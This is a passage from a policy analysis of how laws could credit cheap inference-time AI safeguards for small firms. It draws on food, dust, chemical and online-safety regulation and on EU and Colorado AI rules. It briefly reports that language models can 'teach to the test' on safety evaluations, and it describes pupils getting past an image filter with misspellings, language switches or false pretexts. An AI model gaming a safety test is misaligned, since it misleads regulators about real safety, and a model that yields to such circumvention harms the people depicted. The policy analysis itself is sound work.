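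Regulating both firms works much better. Each would gain if both did more on safety, but neither can trust the other to keep a promise, and the law removes the need for that trust. In the last row, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they did with no rule.

The proof describes a simplified world, and Laufer explains in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that its model "is not a measure of any existing law". The model treats safety as a single quantity that either firm can supply, whereas a guard model and careful training protect against partly different failures. It also fits some deployers better than others. A company that sells access to its AI model earns more when its customers do well, much as the proof assumes. The tutoring firm pays nothing to the developer of its open-weight model, so its compliance would hardly influence that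 developer's spending. The danger is greater when a rule covers thousands of paying customers of the same few sellers and places no requirements on the sellers.

### Forecasts for a credit rule

More firms would probably install some protection if the rules gave credit for cheap measures. This forecast is an inference from how firms respond to costs in general, because no study in this literature compares a cheap accepted measure with an expensive one under the same duty. The German survey gives a second reason to expect it, since more than a third of the developers said they didn't know enough about the details of the GDPR, and a rule that named an acceptable measure would remove some of that uncertainty.

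If inference-time alignment earned credit, some firms that had planned to retrain their models only because the law required it would switch from that stronger measure to the cheap one. This forecast rests on reasoning alone. The game model doesn't support it, since the specialist there never does less because of a rule. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many firms switch and how well the cheap measure works.

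Suppose 1,000 firms have equal traffic. Under a strict rule, 300 retrain and cut their harmful replies by 95%, while 700 ignore the law. Harmful replies fall by 28.5% overall. Under a credit rule, 600 firms install a guard, including all 300 that would have retrained. If the guard catches 90% of harmful replies, the overall reduction is 54%. If it catches 31%, as in the difficult test described earlier, the reduction is under 19%, which is worse than under the strict rule. The two rules reduce harmful replies equally if the guard catches 47.5%. These participation rates are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, but a regulator that knew the guard's catch rate could at least work out how many additional firms it needed to attract.

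Some firms would stay small to keep the credit. There is evidence for this, but it comes from labour law, and the effect is likely to be weaker for companies that can grow without hiring.

Other firms would avoid retraining if changing the weights ended the credit. The closest evidence is that firms stored less data after the GDPR made storing it more expensive. Storing less personal data was one of the GDPR's aims, but it is unclear whether less retraining would improve or reduce safety. A firm that retrained less might avoid accidentally weakening its model's safety training, but it might also skip fine-tuning that would help the model handle self-harm better.

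Model sellers might also do less safety work, as the game model predicts, but nobody has yet shown this happening under a real AI rule.

The GDPR studies are of limited use for judging safety. They measure storage, suppliers, revenue and the number of products, and Demirer and colleagues state that they don't measure the benefits of privacy. An app that disappears stops collecting data, which is a gain for privacy whatever else people lose. But if the tutoring firm withdraws its chatbot, its pupils may take their homework to a general chatbot with better safeguards, or to one with none.

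## Choosing a kind of standard for many small firms

A rule that credits cheap safety measures must specify how a firm qualifies for the credit. Regulators of food, construction dust, chemical waste and online content have had to write such rules for thousands of small firms. Their experience suggests using a list of accepted measures, backed by a small test in each firm's own product and random inspections.

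### Three kinds of standard

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by which stage of a firm's work they govern. A specified-measures standard requires a firm to use particular equipment or follow particular steps. A performance-based standard sets a required result and lets the firm choose the method. A management-based standard governs planning, so the firm must analyse its own risks, decide how to control them and, usually, carry out the plan.

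A specified-measures standard might require the tutoring firm to use a guard model from an official list. A performance-based standard might require its chatbot to have a harmful-reply rate below 0.1% on a stated test. A management-based standard would require the firm to write down how its chatbot could harm pupils, choose its safeguards and keep records of their use.

Coglianese and Lazer propose choosing a kind of standard based on how much it costs the government to measure results and how similar the firms are, both at a given moment and over time.

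| | Firms are alike and change slowly | Firms differ or change quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Results are cheap to measure | Specified measures or performance | Performance |
| Results are expensive to measure | Specified measures | Management |

If an inspector can measure pollution at the chimney, the government doesn't need to regulate how the factory reduces it. If every factory uses the same furnace, officials can find one good filter and require it everywhere. When neither is true, each firm knows far more than the government about its own risks, and a management-based rule is meant to make the firm use that knowledge to plan how to control them. Coglianese and Lazer warn that the same conditions make it hard for an inspector to tell a good plan from a bad one.

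### Where deployers of language models fall

Software can save every chatbot reply and a person can read a sample, but harmful replies are rare, which makes their rate hard to measure. If the tutoring firm reads 2,000 replies and finds none harmful, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.15%, which would still allow 300 harmful replies a month. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, it would have to read about 30,000 replies without finding a harmful one. At two minutes a reply and $60 an hour, that would cost $60,000.

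Measuring how well a safeguard catches known harmful examples is much cheaper. Checking 100 harmful drafts by hand would cost about $200. If a guard blocks 90 of them, its true catch rate for drafts of that kind is probably between 82% and 95%. That result is only weak evidence of how well the guard catches other kinds of drafts, and it doesn't measure how often pupils receive harmful replies.

Deployers run different kinds of products. A homework chatbot, a bank's assistant and a clinic's note-taker have different users and pose different dangers. These products also change quickly, since a firm may replace the underlying model twice a year. By Coglianese and Lazer's tests, deployers therefore seem to need a management-based standard.

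But Coglianese and Lazer add that a regulator can apply the two tests to parts of a problem separately. Thousands of different products may use the same downloaded guard, which makes the guard a uniform component. A request for instructions to make a weapon is also much the same whether it goes to a homework chatbot or a bank's. Few firms besides the tutoring firm, though, have to decide how frankly to discuss drugs with a fourteen-year-old. A single rule could therefore specify measures for the common dangers and require a plan for the rest.

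### The weaknesses of performance-based standards

Economists have long favoured performance-based standards because they let firms look for the cheapest way to comply, but small firms may gain little from that freedom. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) summarises a workshop where officials and researchers noted that searching for a method costs money, particularly for small firms, and that some firms would rather the government told them exactly what to do. The workshop's organisers also looked for systematic studies comparing these standards with other kinds and found none, so the case for performance-based standards rested mostly on theory.

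Firms must pay for measurement as well as the search. A large company can spread the cost of a $4,000 test over millions of customers, but the tutoring firm would pay nearly as much for the test as for a year of its guard model. The workshop's participants agreed that these standards work best when someone can observe actual performance. For rare disasters, firms have to predict performance with models, and one participant feared "legitimate self-delusion" by firms that interpret their own data favourably.

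Firms may also improve their score without improving safety. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, published in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese calls this "teaching to the test" and distinguishes it from outright fraud such as Volkswagen's evasion of emissions limits. Chen and colleagues' experiment with a single safety test showed that language models are prone to it.

A test can also leave out something that matters. The essay describes an American rule that required child-resistant medicine containers. Manufacturers complied with caps that adults also found hard to open, so some people left their bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators eventually added a test of whether adults could open the containers. A chatbot rule that measured only harmful replies would have the same flaw, because a firm could pass with a chatbot that refuses too many harmless questions.

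However, workshop participants pointed out that a rule can require a piece of equipment without anyone knowing how much safety it provides. A performance-based standard at least requires officials to state the result they want.

### Hazard plans in meat plants

In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) required meat and poultry plants to adopt a management system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Each plant had to list the hazards at every stage of production and identify the points where it could control them. It then had to set a limit for each point, check that it was met, correct any failures and keep records. For example, a plant that cooks sausages might treat cooking as a control point and set a minimum temperature and time.

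The rule was a hybrid. Besides hazard plans, according to the Federal Register (1996), it required written sanitation procedures and regular tests for bacteria, and it set performance standards for *Salmonella* in slaughter and ground-meat plants. Officials phased in the hazard plans by plant size. Plants with more than 500 employees had to comply by January 1998, those with 10 to 500 by January 1999, and the smallest by January 2000.

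The USDA Economic Research Service's *Meat and Poultry Plants' Food Safety Investments* reports what plants said the whole rule cost them. The table shows the average cost in cents per pound of meat for the smallest fifth and the largest fifth of plants.

| Type of plant | Yearly cost, smallest | Yearly cost, largest | Long-term investment, smallest | Long-term investment, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
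| Cattle slaughter | 2.3 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| Hog slaughter | 1.6 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| Poultry slaughter | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Cooked meat, no slaughter | 1.8 | 0.5 | 7.9 | 1.9 |
| Raw meat, no slaughter | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

Some groups are small, with only 17 cattle plants in the smallest fifth, but the pattern holds for every type of plant. The USDA Economic Research Service estimated that slaughter costs rose by about a third of a cent per pound across the industry. That average is low because giant plants produce most of the meat, and an official who saw only the average would have missed most of the burden on small plants.

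Writing the plan cost an average plant $6,800 to $8,700, a small part of its total long-term spending of $259,000 to $639,000. Food Industry Executive's *How Much Food Safety Compliance Really Costs for Meat and Poultry* (2017) gives later figures of $13,540 for a plan, or $17,770 with a consultant, and a plant needs a plan for each product.

The smallest plants bought less equipment and mostly added work to existing jobs. Muth, Karns and colleagues (2002), in *Exit of Meat Slaughter Plants During Implementation of the PR/HACCP Regulations*, found in 27 interviews that such a plant typically gave one person, often the owner, about an hour of extra duties a day. An hour each working day would cost the tutoring firm about $15,000 a year, more than three times the yearly cost of its prompt and guard. A management-based rule can therefore be expensive for a small firm even if the firm buys nothing.

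Many smaller plants also stopped making seasonal, ethnic or other specialty products to avoid writing separate plans for them. If an AI rule required a plan for each use, the tutoring firm might drop its chatbot's little-used Latin lessons for the same reason.

Some plants closed. Muth and colleagues compared closures and openings among the smallest federally inspected red-meat slaughter plants, those with fewer than 10 employees or under $2.5 million in sales.

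| | 1993–1996 | 1996–early 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that left | 12.5% | 19.9% |
| Plants that entered | 7.8% | 13.0% |
| Plants at start and end | 639 to 609 | 609 to 567 |

The second period was longer, so the yearly rate of exit rose less than the table suggests, from about 4% to 5% or a little more. Some plants that appeared to leave may only have switched to state inspection. The hazard-plan requirement also didn't apply to these plants until January 2000, near the end of the second period. Most of the plants that left did so before then, perhaps because they expected the requirement, because of the sanitation and testing requirements that began in 1997, or for unrelated reasons.

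*Did the Pathogen Reduction and Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points Regulation* (Muth, Wohlgenant and Karns, 2007) found that small meat slaughter plants were more likely to close during implementation than before it, but less likely afterwards. This would make sense if the rule hastened the closure of plants that were already struggling. *The Real Economic Effects of a Major Food Safety Regulation* (Muth, 2002) found that the total number of meat and poultry plants stayed fairly stable, though a strong economy may have helped.

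Meat did become cleaner after the rule took effect. Coglianese and Lazer report that *Salmonella* fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Illness from seven major food-borne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Neither comparison had a control group, and the *Salmonella* limits may have caused some of the improvement that people attribute to the plans. *Changes in Salmonella Contamination in Meat and Poultry* (Williams, Ebel and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 650,000 samples from 2000 to 2018. It also found an overall decline, but the decline varied between products and over time, and its cause could not be identified from the data.

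The plans were often poor. Coglianese and Lazer cite in-depth government reviews of 47 plants in 2000 and 2001, which found significant violations in 44. Of those 44 plants, 42 had incomplete hazard analyses. The department had inspectors in every plant, but they lacked the training to judge a plan's design, so they could check only whether staff followed it. Two regional offices expected to need up to five more years to review the plans they already had.

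An AI regulator would face the same shortage of expertise and wouldn't be on site every day. A firm also has little reason to write down a danger that an inspector wouldn't notice and that would be expensive to fix. A management-based rule depends on what the firm knows that the regulator doesn't, so it works badly when the firm gains by withholding that knowledge.

### A list of dust controls for building sites

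Cutting concrete or brick releases silica dust, which can cause lung disease and cancer. In 2016 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited workers' exposure to 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air, averaged over an eight-hour shift. A builder could comply by measuring exposure and keeping it below the limit, or by following a list of controls called Table 1.

The table covers 18 common tasks. For a handheld power saw, it requires a built-in system that continuously feeds water to the blade. A worker needs a respirator only when using the saw indoors or for more than four hours. The legal text, reproduced in *Option 1*, a guide to the standard, requires employers to "fully and properly implement" the listed controls. An employer who does so for a task does not have to measure dust for it.

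The list matters most to small employers. OSHA's *Summary of Major PRA-related Public Comments from Respirable Crystalline Silica Final Rule* includes an objection that small firms don't have the past air measurements they would need to prove compliance by other means. Other small contractors wanted to keep a flexible option for assessing exposure. Offering both routes let a firm choose whether to pay for the listed equipment or for measurement.

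An early draft nearly defeated the purpose of the simple route by requiring builders to operate equipment without emitting visible dust. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, warned that employers would be very unlikely to use the table with that condition. The final version instead requires employers to follow the manufacturer's instructions for minimising dust. A list is much less useful to a small firm if a vague extra condition leaves the firm unsure whether it has complied.

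Builders' use of the controls rose after the rule took effect. Dickerson and Goldberg surveyed 696 firms in 2014 and 402 in 2021 (*Silica exposure controls usage in masonry and concrete trades*, 2025). The firms rated how often they used each control from 1 (never) to 5 (always), and gave a 0 if they didn't use the tool.

| Control | In OSHA's table? | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handheld grinder, dust collection | Yes | 2.88 | 4.76 |
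| Hammer drill, dust collection | Yes | 1.71 | 4.03 |
| Stationary saw, water | Yes | 3.15 | 4.31 |
| Handheld saw, water | Yes | 1.11 | 1.87 |
| Handheld saw, dust collection | Only for fibre-cement board | 2.01 | 4.12 |
| Sweeping compound | No | 0.33 | 0.44 |

Most of the listed controls became more common, but use of sweeping compound barely changed. Water is the listed control for most handheld saws, and its use rose too little to be statistically significant. Meanwhile, firms rapidly took up dust collection for these saws, which the table accepts for only one material. Some respondents said that water systems for the saws were hard to find, so a regulator that lists a measure has to make sure small firms can buy it.

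The results are encouraging but not conclusive. The firms reported their own behaviour, the response rate fell from 41% to 23%, and the published results don't separate small firms from large ones. Firms without a tool were also counted as zero, so an average can rise just because more firms use that tool.

Cothern, Brazile and Autenrieth (2023), in *The Evaluation of Worker Exposure to Airborne Silica Dust*, checked whether the controls kept dust below the limit. They took 51 air samples from 19 workers on one Colorado building site while at least one of the specified controls was in use. If the measured levels had lasted for eight hours, 15 samples would have exceeded the limit. If the workers had done the task for four hours and breathed clean air for the rest of the eight hours, 8 samples would have exceeded it.

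Dust levels varied greatly by task. On the eight-hour assumption, 80% of the grinding samples were over the limit and none of the jackhammering samples were. Levels were also higher in light wind, in partly enclosed spaces and where other work had already made the air dusty. Cothern and colleagues couldn't inspect the equipment closely because of pandemic restrictions, so poor maintenance may explain some of the results. The table also requires respirators for some of this work, so workers sometimes breathe less dust than is in the air. Still, a builder could use a listed control and leave workers exposed to more dust than OSHA intended, and nobody would find out because the builder doesn't have to measure exposure.

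OSHA often cited small builders, but the fines were low. Mason Contractors Association of America's *New Data on OSHA Enforcement of Silica Exposure Standard* (2019) reports that silica was the second most common citation for mason contractors, with an average fine of $1,590. The association said that complying cost far less than that, though it also sells the training it recommends. But CISC, a coalition of construction trade associations, told OSHA that large and small contractors still found compliance challenging, and it asked for a longer list of specified measures. Builders mostly wanted more such measures, which suggests that they valued certainty more than freedom to choose their own methods.

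### Self-certification in small Massachusetts shops

Massachusetts's Toxics Use Reduction Act required heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans to use less, but did not require them to follow those plans. Coglianese and Lazer report the state's figure that toxic chemical use fell 41% between 1990 and 1999. Emissions also fell faster than the national average in many nearby states without such a law, so the planning duty probably didn't cause the whole decline.

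Asking a dry cleaner with four employees for a similar plan would have made little sense. In the late 1990s the state created the Environmental Results Program for about 2,000 dry cleaners, printers and photo processors. Most had never been part of the permit system. The program replaced individual permits with common rules for each trade and a workbook that explained them in plain language.

Each year, the owner worked through a checklist and signed a statement that the shop complied. An owner who found a violation had to file a plan with a date for correcting it. This gave owners a safe way to admit a problem, which a yes-or-no declaration would not have done. Owners who signed a false statement faced legal penalties.

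Officials then inspected a random sample before the first certifications and again afterwards, scoring the same practices each time. Random samples are useful because their precision depends mainly on the number of firms inspected. If an AI regulator inspected 100 randomly chosen small deployers and found that 30 lacked a working safeguard, the share among all small deployers would probably be between about 21% and 39%, whether there were 2,000 of them or 20,000. The regulator could also estimate how many firms certify falsely by comparing each inspected firm's certificate with what inspectors find.

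The state reported better practices after certification began, though some improved much more than others. A before-and-after comparison of the same trades can't rule out other causes, such as cleaner equipment coming onto the market. The program also depended on the shops being alike. A workbook can cover how every dry cleaner should store the same solvent, but a checklist of that length couldn't cover every use of a chatbot.

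Random inspections give the regulator good information but may not deter violations. If the regulator inspects 100 of 2,000 firms a year, each has a 5% chance of a visit. The tutoring firm would then save money by spending the extra $6,900 a year on a guard and a test only if the fine exceeded $138,000. A regulator that couldn't impose such a fine could inspect more often, or visit firms that failed to certify.

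### Ofcom's codes for online services

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers websites and apps where users can share content, from the largest social networks to hobby forums. Ofcom, the communications regulator, publishes codes of practice that list recommended measures. A service that adopts the measures recommended for it counts as complying with the matching legal duty. It may use other measures instead but must keep a written record of what it did and how that meets the duty.

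Every service must first assess its own risks, which is a management-based duty. The measures Ofcom recommends then depend on the service's assessed risks and its size. Ofcom treats a service as large if it has more than seven million monthly UK users. It expects more of large services, but a small one can also face demanding measures if its risks are high. For example, Ofcom recommends that high-risk file-sharing services of any size automatically check uploads against known images of child sexual abuse. An exemption based on headcount would excuse a tiny firm that runs such a service from this check.

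This arrangement gives small firms a legally safe option without forbidding better methods. Coglianese and Nash's workshop recommended similar hybrids, in which a firm may use a different method if it shows that the method works as well as the prescribed one. Participants also noticed that codes of practice can end up working like the prescriptive rules they were meant to replace. A small firm has good reason to copy the list even when another measure would suit it better, because it would have to justify the other measure.

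The best-known complaint came in December 2024, when the operator of a London cycling forum announced plans to close it and about 300 other small communities on the same platform because of the work and personal liability the law might bring. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Other volunteer-run forums also announced closures. Ofcom replied that small, low-risk services would have fairly little to do, and offered an online tool to guide them.

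Both sides may be right. The measures for a quiet hobby forum can be cheap, but it is daunting for a volunteer to work out which ones apply when the maximum fine is enormous. A volunteer who earns little from the forum also loses little money by closing it, much like the developers who withdrew apps under data protection law. These announcements don't show how common closures were, and the duties on illegal content began only in March 2025, so there is little good evidence yet on whether the codes have reduced harm. A regulator could reduce the fear at little expense by asking a firm a few questions and then telling it exactly which measures it needs.

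### Which standard suits which method

A single kind of standard would fit some inference-time methods badly, because the methods differ in how far one setting works across products.

| Method | Suitable standard | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | Specified version and settings, with a small test in the firm's product | The software is the same everywhere, but its accuracy varies with the requests |
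| System prompt and worked examples | A short written plan, with required test conversations | Each product needs its own instructions |
| Best-of-N | Specified scoring model and minimum number of drafts, with a small test | Results depend on how often the main model writes a safe draft |
| Score mixing and activation steering | Performance-based | Settings that work with one model can fail with another |

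Guard models are the best candidates for a list. A regulator or developer can test one version thoroughly and share the cost among thousands of users, which removes the main weakness of performance-based standards for small firms. The list would have to specify each model's blocking threshold as well as its name, or firms could comply by running a listed model at a setting that blocks almost nothing.

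Checking a guard's threshold requires a different kind of inspection from checking that the guard is installed. Coglianese and Lazer note that an occasional visit can confirm that a food plant has bought refrigeration equipment, but that workers may clean surfaces properly only while an inspector is watching. A firm installs a guard once, as a plant installs a refrigerator, but can change the threshold in seconds. Software can log every change automatically, so an inspector of AI deployers could have better records than a food inspector does.

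System prompts are hard to specify in a standard because an instruction that helps a tutoring chatbot may be useless to a bank. A firm could use a workbook like the Massachusetts one to list its main dangers, write an instruction for each and try the instructions in a few long conversations. Many plants couldn't write a complete hazard analysis even with Department of Agriculture inspectors on site, which is a reason to keep the firm's plan short and to provide examples.

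Activation steering is at the other extreme. Gan and colleagues needed very different strengths for different models, so no official could list a single strength for all of them. A firm that wants credit for such a method should have to measure the result. Few small firms will choose to do this, and those that do will probably have the expertise.

The comparison with building dust has limits. Water on a saw blade suppresses dust in much the same way on every site, although Cothern and colleagues found that wind and background dust affect what workers breathe. A guard's effect is less consistent. The one Xu and colleagues tested stopped most attacks of one family but under a third of another. Pupils can also look for ways past a filter and share them with the whole class, a problem that dust control doesn't have.

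For this reason, an AI rule shouldn't copy the part of Table 1 that exempts a firm from all measurement. A test with 100 harmful examples suited to the firm's product and 100 borderline but harmless ones would cost about $400 to check by hand. It couldn't prove that harmful replies were rare, but it would usually expose a guard that caught 31% of them instead of 90%, or one that refused ordinary requests for homework help.

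## What AI laws already accept

At least one AI law already lets firms meet a safety duty with prompts and filters, provided these measures work. The European Union adopted it in July 2026 to stop software that makes fake nude pictures. American states have mostly given firms relief for reasons such as being small, following a recognised framework or hiring an auditor, rather than for using a safety measure. Colorado has since withdrawn two of these forms of relief.

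### The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act to ban generating child sexual abuse material. It also bans generating realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. A European Parliament press release, *AI Act* (2026), reports that members approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

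Many general image generators can make such pictures if nothing stops them, so banning every system with that ability would have taken ordinary tools off the market. The regulation bans a provider from releasing a system in only two situations. Either the provider intends the system to make this material, or all of the following are true:

- The system's design, training or features make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
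- Users can get it without "significant technical modification".
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that someone observes or reports.

The ban therefore does not apply to a general system with adequate safeguards, so the provider gets full credit for them.

Recital 12 gives examples of the safeguards the lawmakers had in mind. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the articles but which don't create duties themselves. The table groups the recital's examples by when they act.

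| When the measure acts | Examples in recital 12 |
|---|---|
| During training | Cleaning the data, training the model to refuse |
| While the system runs | Safe prompts, guardrails on prompts, output controls, content classifiers and filters |
| In running the service | Limits on use, detection of abuse, a way to report material and have it removed |

Neither the recital nor the article requires a provider to retrain a model. The recital also doesn't rank these measures, so inference-time alignment has the same standing as refusal training.

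A service that adopts the measures recommended in Ofcom's codes counts as complying. Under recital 12, however, adopting a listed measure is not enough. The safeguards must match the state of the art, which rules out filters that better ones surpassed long ago. They must also "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the banned material in each specific case, so proof of buying a filter does not show compliance.

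Safeguards must also be reasonable for the specific AI system. The recital does not mention the provider's size or budget at this point, so a company with 12 employees has to meet the same standard as one with 12,000. Because the standard is performance-based, with a list of examples but no numerical threshold, a small firm can choose from a wide range of methods but can't be sure that it has done enough.

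The two texts also set different standards. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital would accept a sufficient reduction. Suppose a filter stops 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent. A user who tries ten times still has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A provider could argue that a 90% reduction per attempt is sufficient, but it would struggle to argue that the filter reliably prevents the material. Courts will have to settle the point, and until they do, a cautious firm should follow the article.

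### Foreseeable circumvention and the duty to correct

Suppose the tutoring firm adds an image generator so that its chatbot can illustrate biology answers. A pupil uploads a classmate's photograph and asks for a nude version. When the filter blocks the request, the pupil misspells the key words, switches language or claims that the picture is for an anatomy project. These attempts take no technical skill and are easy to predict, so the firm's safeguards must cope with them.

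The firm doesn't have to stop everyone. A skilled outsider who retrained the underlying open-weight model to produce such pictures would almost certainly be making a significant technical modification.

A filter that a developer ships with downloadable weights is a harder case, because the user runs the software and may be able to disable the filter by deleting a few lines of code. The regulation does not define "significant", and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether deleting a few lines qualifies. The tutoring firm doesn't have this problem because its filter runs on a server that pupils can't reach. The same filter could therefore earn credit in a hosted product but not in a downloadable one.

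The duty to correct misuse begins once something has gone wrong. If the classmate's parents report a picture, the firm has to respond, for example by blocking the wording that produced it. Recital 12 requires corrective measures only where they are reasonable, taking into account how the provider released the system. A firm that runs a website can change it for every user at once, but the developer of an open model can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

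Inference-time methods are well suited to this duty because a firm can lower a filter's threshold or add a rule in an afternoon. Retraining takes longer and, as the experiments with AI researchers showed, can weaken the model in unintended ways.

Buyers of a system, whom EU law calls deployers, have a much lighter duty. The law bans them only from using a system for the purpose of making the material. A school that buys the tutoring firm's chatbot does not break this rule if the filter is weak or the chatbot produces the material by accident.

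The tutoring firm can't use that protection. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and releases it under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. Firms outside the EU are covered if they place the system on the EU market. The tutoring firm is therefore the provider of its chatbot, though not of the model the chatbot is built around, which came from someone else. Many firms that think of themselves as deployers are in the same position.

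### What the EU gives small firms

The amended Act takes its size categories from two official recommendations. To qualify for a category, a firm must stay within the staff limit and at least one of the financial limits.

| Category | Staff | Yearly turnover | Balance sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | Under 10 | Up to €2 million | Up to €2 million |
| Small | Under 50 | Up to €10 million | Up to €10 million |
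| Medium | Under 250 | Up to €50 million | Up to €43 million |
| Small mid-cap | Under 750 | Up to €150 million | Up to €129 million |

Three articles reduce the paperwork for firms whose systems the Act classes as high-risk. Article 11 requires technical documentation, but small and medium-sized firms and small mid-caps may supply it on a simplified form. The Commission must design the form, and outside assessors must accept it.

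Article 17 requires a quality management system, the set of written procedures that made up most of the compliance cost in the official estimates. Firms may scale it to their size, but they must keep the "degree of rigour and the level of protection" that the Act requires.

Article 63 lets some firms follow a simplified version of parts of that system. Before the amendment, only micro firms qualified, and the tutoring firm would have had three employees too many. All small and medium-sized firms now qualify, unless they have partner or linked enterprises. Another company generally counts as a partner if it holds at least 25% of the shares or votes, with exceptions for some investors, such as venture capital funds. If a textbook publisher bought a quarter of the tutoring firm, the firm could lose the relief even if its headcount stayed the same.

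How much money Article 63 saves will depend on guidelines that the Commission has to write, which must simplify the quality system "without affecting the level of protection". The articles let a small firm write less about its safeguards, but none of them allows it a higher harmful-reply rate. This is sensible because a harmful reply is just as bad for a pupil when it comes from a small company's chatbot, while a long manual adds little for twelve people who share an office.

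Fines are the main substantive rule that depends on a firm's size. The maximum for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large firms and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. If the tutoring firm's turnover were €1 million, its maximum fine would be €70,000. Small mid-caps get the lower figure only for lesser breaches. The lower maximum protects small firms from ruin, but it also weakens deterrence. If an image filter and its yearly test cost about as much as the text guard, the maximum fine alone would justify buying them only if the firm had close to a one-in-ten chance of paying it each year.

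### The EU code for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build products on. In July 2025, independent experts working with the Commission finished a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. Its safety chapter covers only models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, which only the largest developers reach.

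The chapter's examples of safety mitigations include filtering the training data, monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and outputs, fine-tuning the model to refuse some requests, and releasing the model in stages. Like recital 12, the chapter lists filters alongside training without ranking them. Under the code, mitigations should also withstand deliberate attack, including attempts to undo them by fine-tuning, and suit the way the developer releases the model.

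A developer gets only partial credit for a filter here. It must also identify and measure its model's risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and report serious incidents, none of which a filter can do.

The code carries limited legal weight. Providers may rely on it to show compliance, but codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity" (recital 41 of the amending regulation), which would require officials to treat a product as compliant unless they can show otherwise. The Act reserves that presumption mainly for official technical standards. Those standards were late, which is one reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties.

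Lawmakers can also give stronger credit. The European Union added a provision under which high-risk AI systems that meet certain conditions in its cybersecurity law "shall be deemed to comply" with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. No similar provision covers prompts or filters. A technical standard could eventually allow similar credit for high-risk systems by describing a filter and how to test it.

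### When changing a model makes a firm responsible for it

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a firm that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original training. Even then, those duties cover only the modification.

The threshold is enormous for a small firm. Training computation is roughly

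C = 6 × W × T

where W is the number of weights and T is the number of tokens the model processes in training. A firm that fine-tunes a model keeps W about the same, so the comparison comes down to tokens. Meta, which developed Llama 3.1, trained it on about 15 trillion of them. A third of that is 5 trillion. The adapter priced earlier for the tutoring firm needs about 9 million, so the firm could do more than 500,000 times as much fine-tuning before it reached the line. At $0.48 per million tokens, reaching it would cost $2.4 million.

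Methods that leave the weights alone use no training computation on the main model, so they can't make a firm a model provider under this EU test. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't make it one either. As far as this test is concerned, the tutoring firm can therefore choose a filter or an adapter, whichever works better. The guidelines don't bind courts, and they don't change the firm's separate status as the provider of its chatbot.

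### Colorado's small-firm exemption and its repeal

Colorado's 2024 AI law treated fine-tuning in the opposite way. It covered systems that make or help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or admit them to a school. Deployers had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact and publish a statement about the systems they used.

A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time staff was exempt from all three duties if it did not train the system on its own data, kept to the uses the developer had described, and passed on any impact assessment the developer had supplied. It still had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

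Three hypothetical twelve-person firms use the same software to rank job applicants. One adds a filter that catches biased explanations, one adds nothing, and one fine-tunes the software on its own hiring records to make it fairer. The first two would have kept the exemption and the third would have lost it, so the rule favoured inference-time methods without requiring any. Lawmakers had a plausible reason to exclude firms that retrain on their own hiring records, since those records may contain the bias the law was meant to prevent. But the exclusion would also have discouraged retraining that made the software fairer.

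Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor reports that the 2024 law also let companies claim a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability, if they complied with a recognised framework. They could use the AI risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the international AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent.

Colorado postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026, but in May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that begins on 1 January 2027. The exemption therefore had little chance to change what small firms did, and it provides no evidence of how they would have responded.

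The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, contains neither the exemption for small firms nor the safe harbour. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that the new act also omits the risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care. Small firms will not need the exemption, because the duties it covered will no longer exist.

The remaining duties mostly concern information. A deployer must tell people when software will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the deployer has 30 days to explain the software's role. People can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, where that is commercially reasonable. A bank can't use a safety filter to explain why it refused a loan, so inference-time alignment could earn almost no credit under the act.

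The act does not cover chatbots that answer questions or make recommendations, provided that nobody markets or configures them for important decisions and an acceptable-use policy forbids using their output for such decisions. The firm gets credit for having the policy, which can be a single sentence in its terms of service, whether or not customers obey it.

Enforcement is also fairly lenient. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the act's duties. Until 2030, the Attorney General must usually give a firm 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, if a fix is possible. Firms that violate the act knowingly or repeatedly don't get this chance.

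The new act sets a fixed start date, but the law firm Davis Polk describes that date as conditional on the Attorney General finishing the necessary rules in time. Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, advises consumer businesses to prepare for uncertainty as state enforcement, civil suits and federal action converge.

### Colorado's chatbot law

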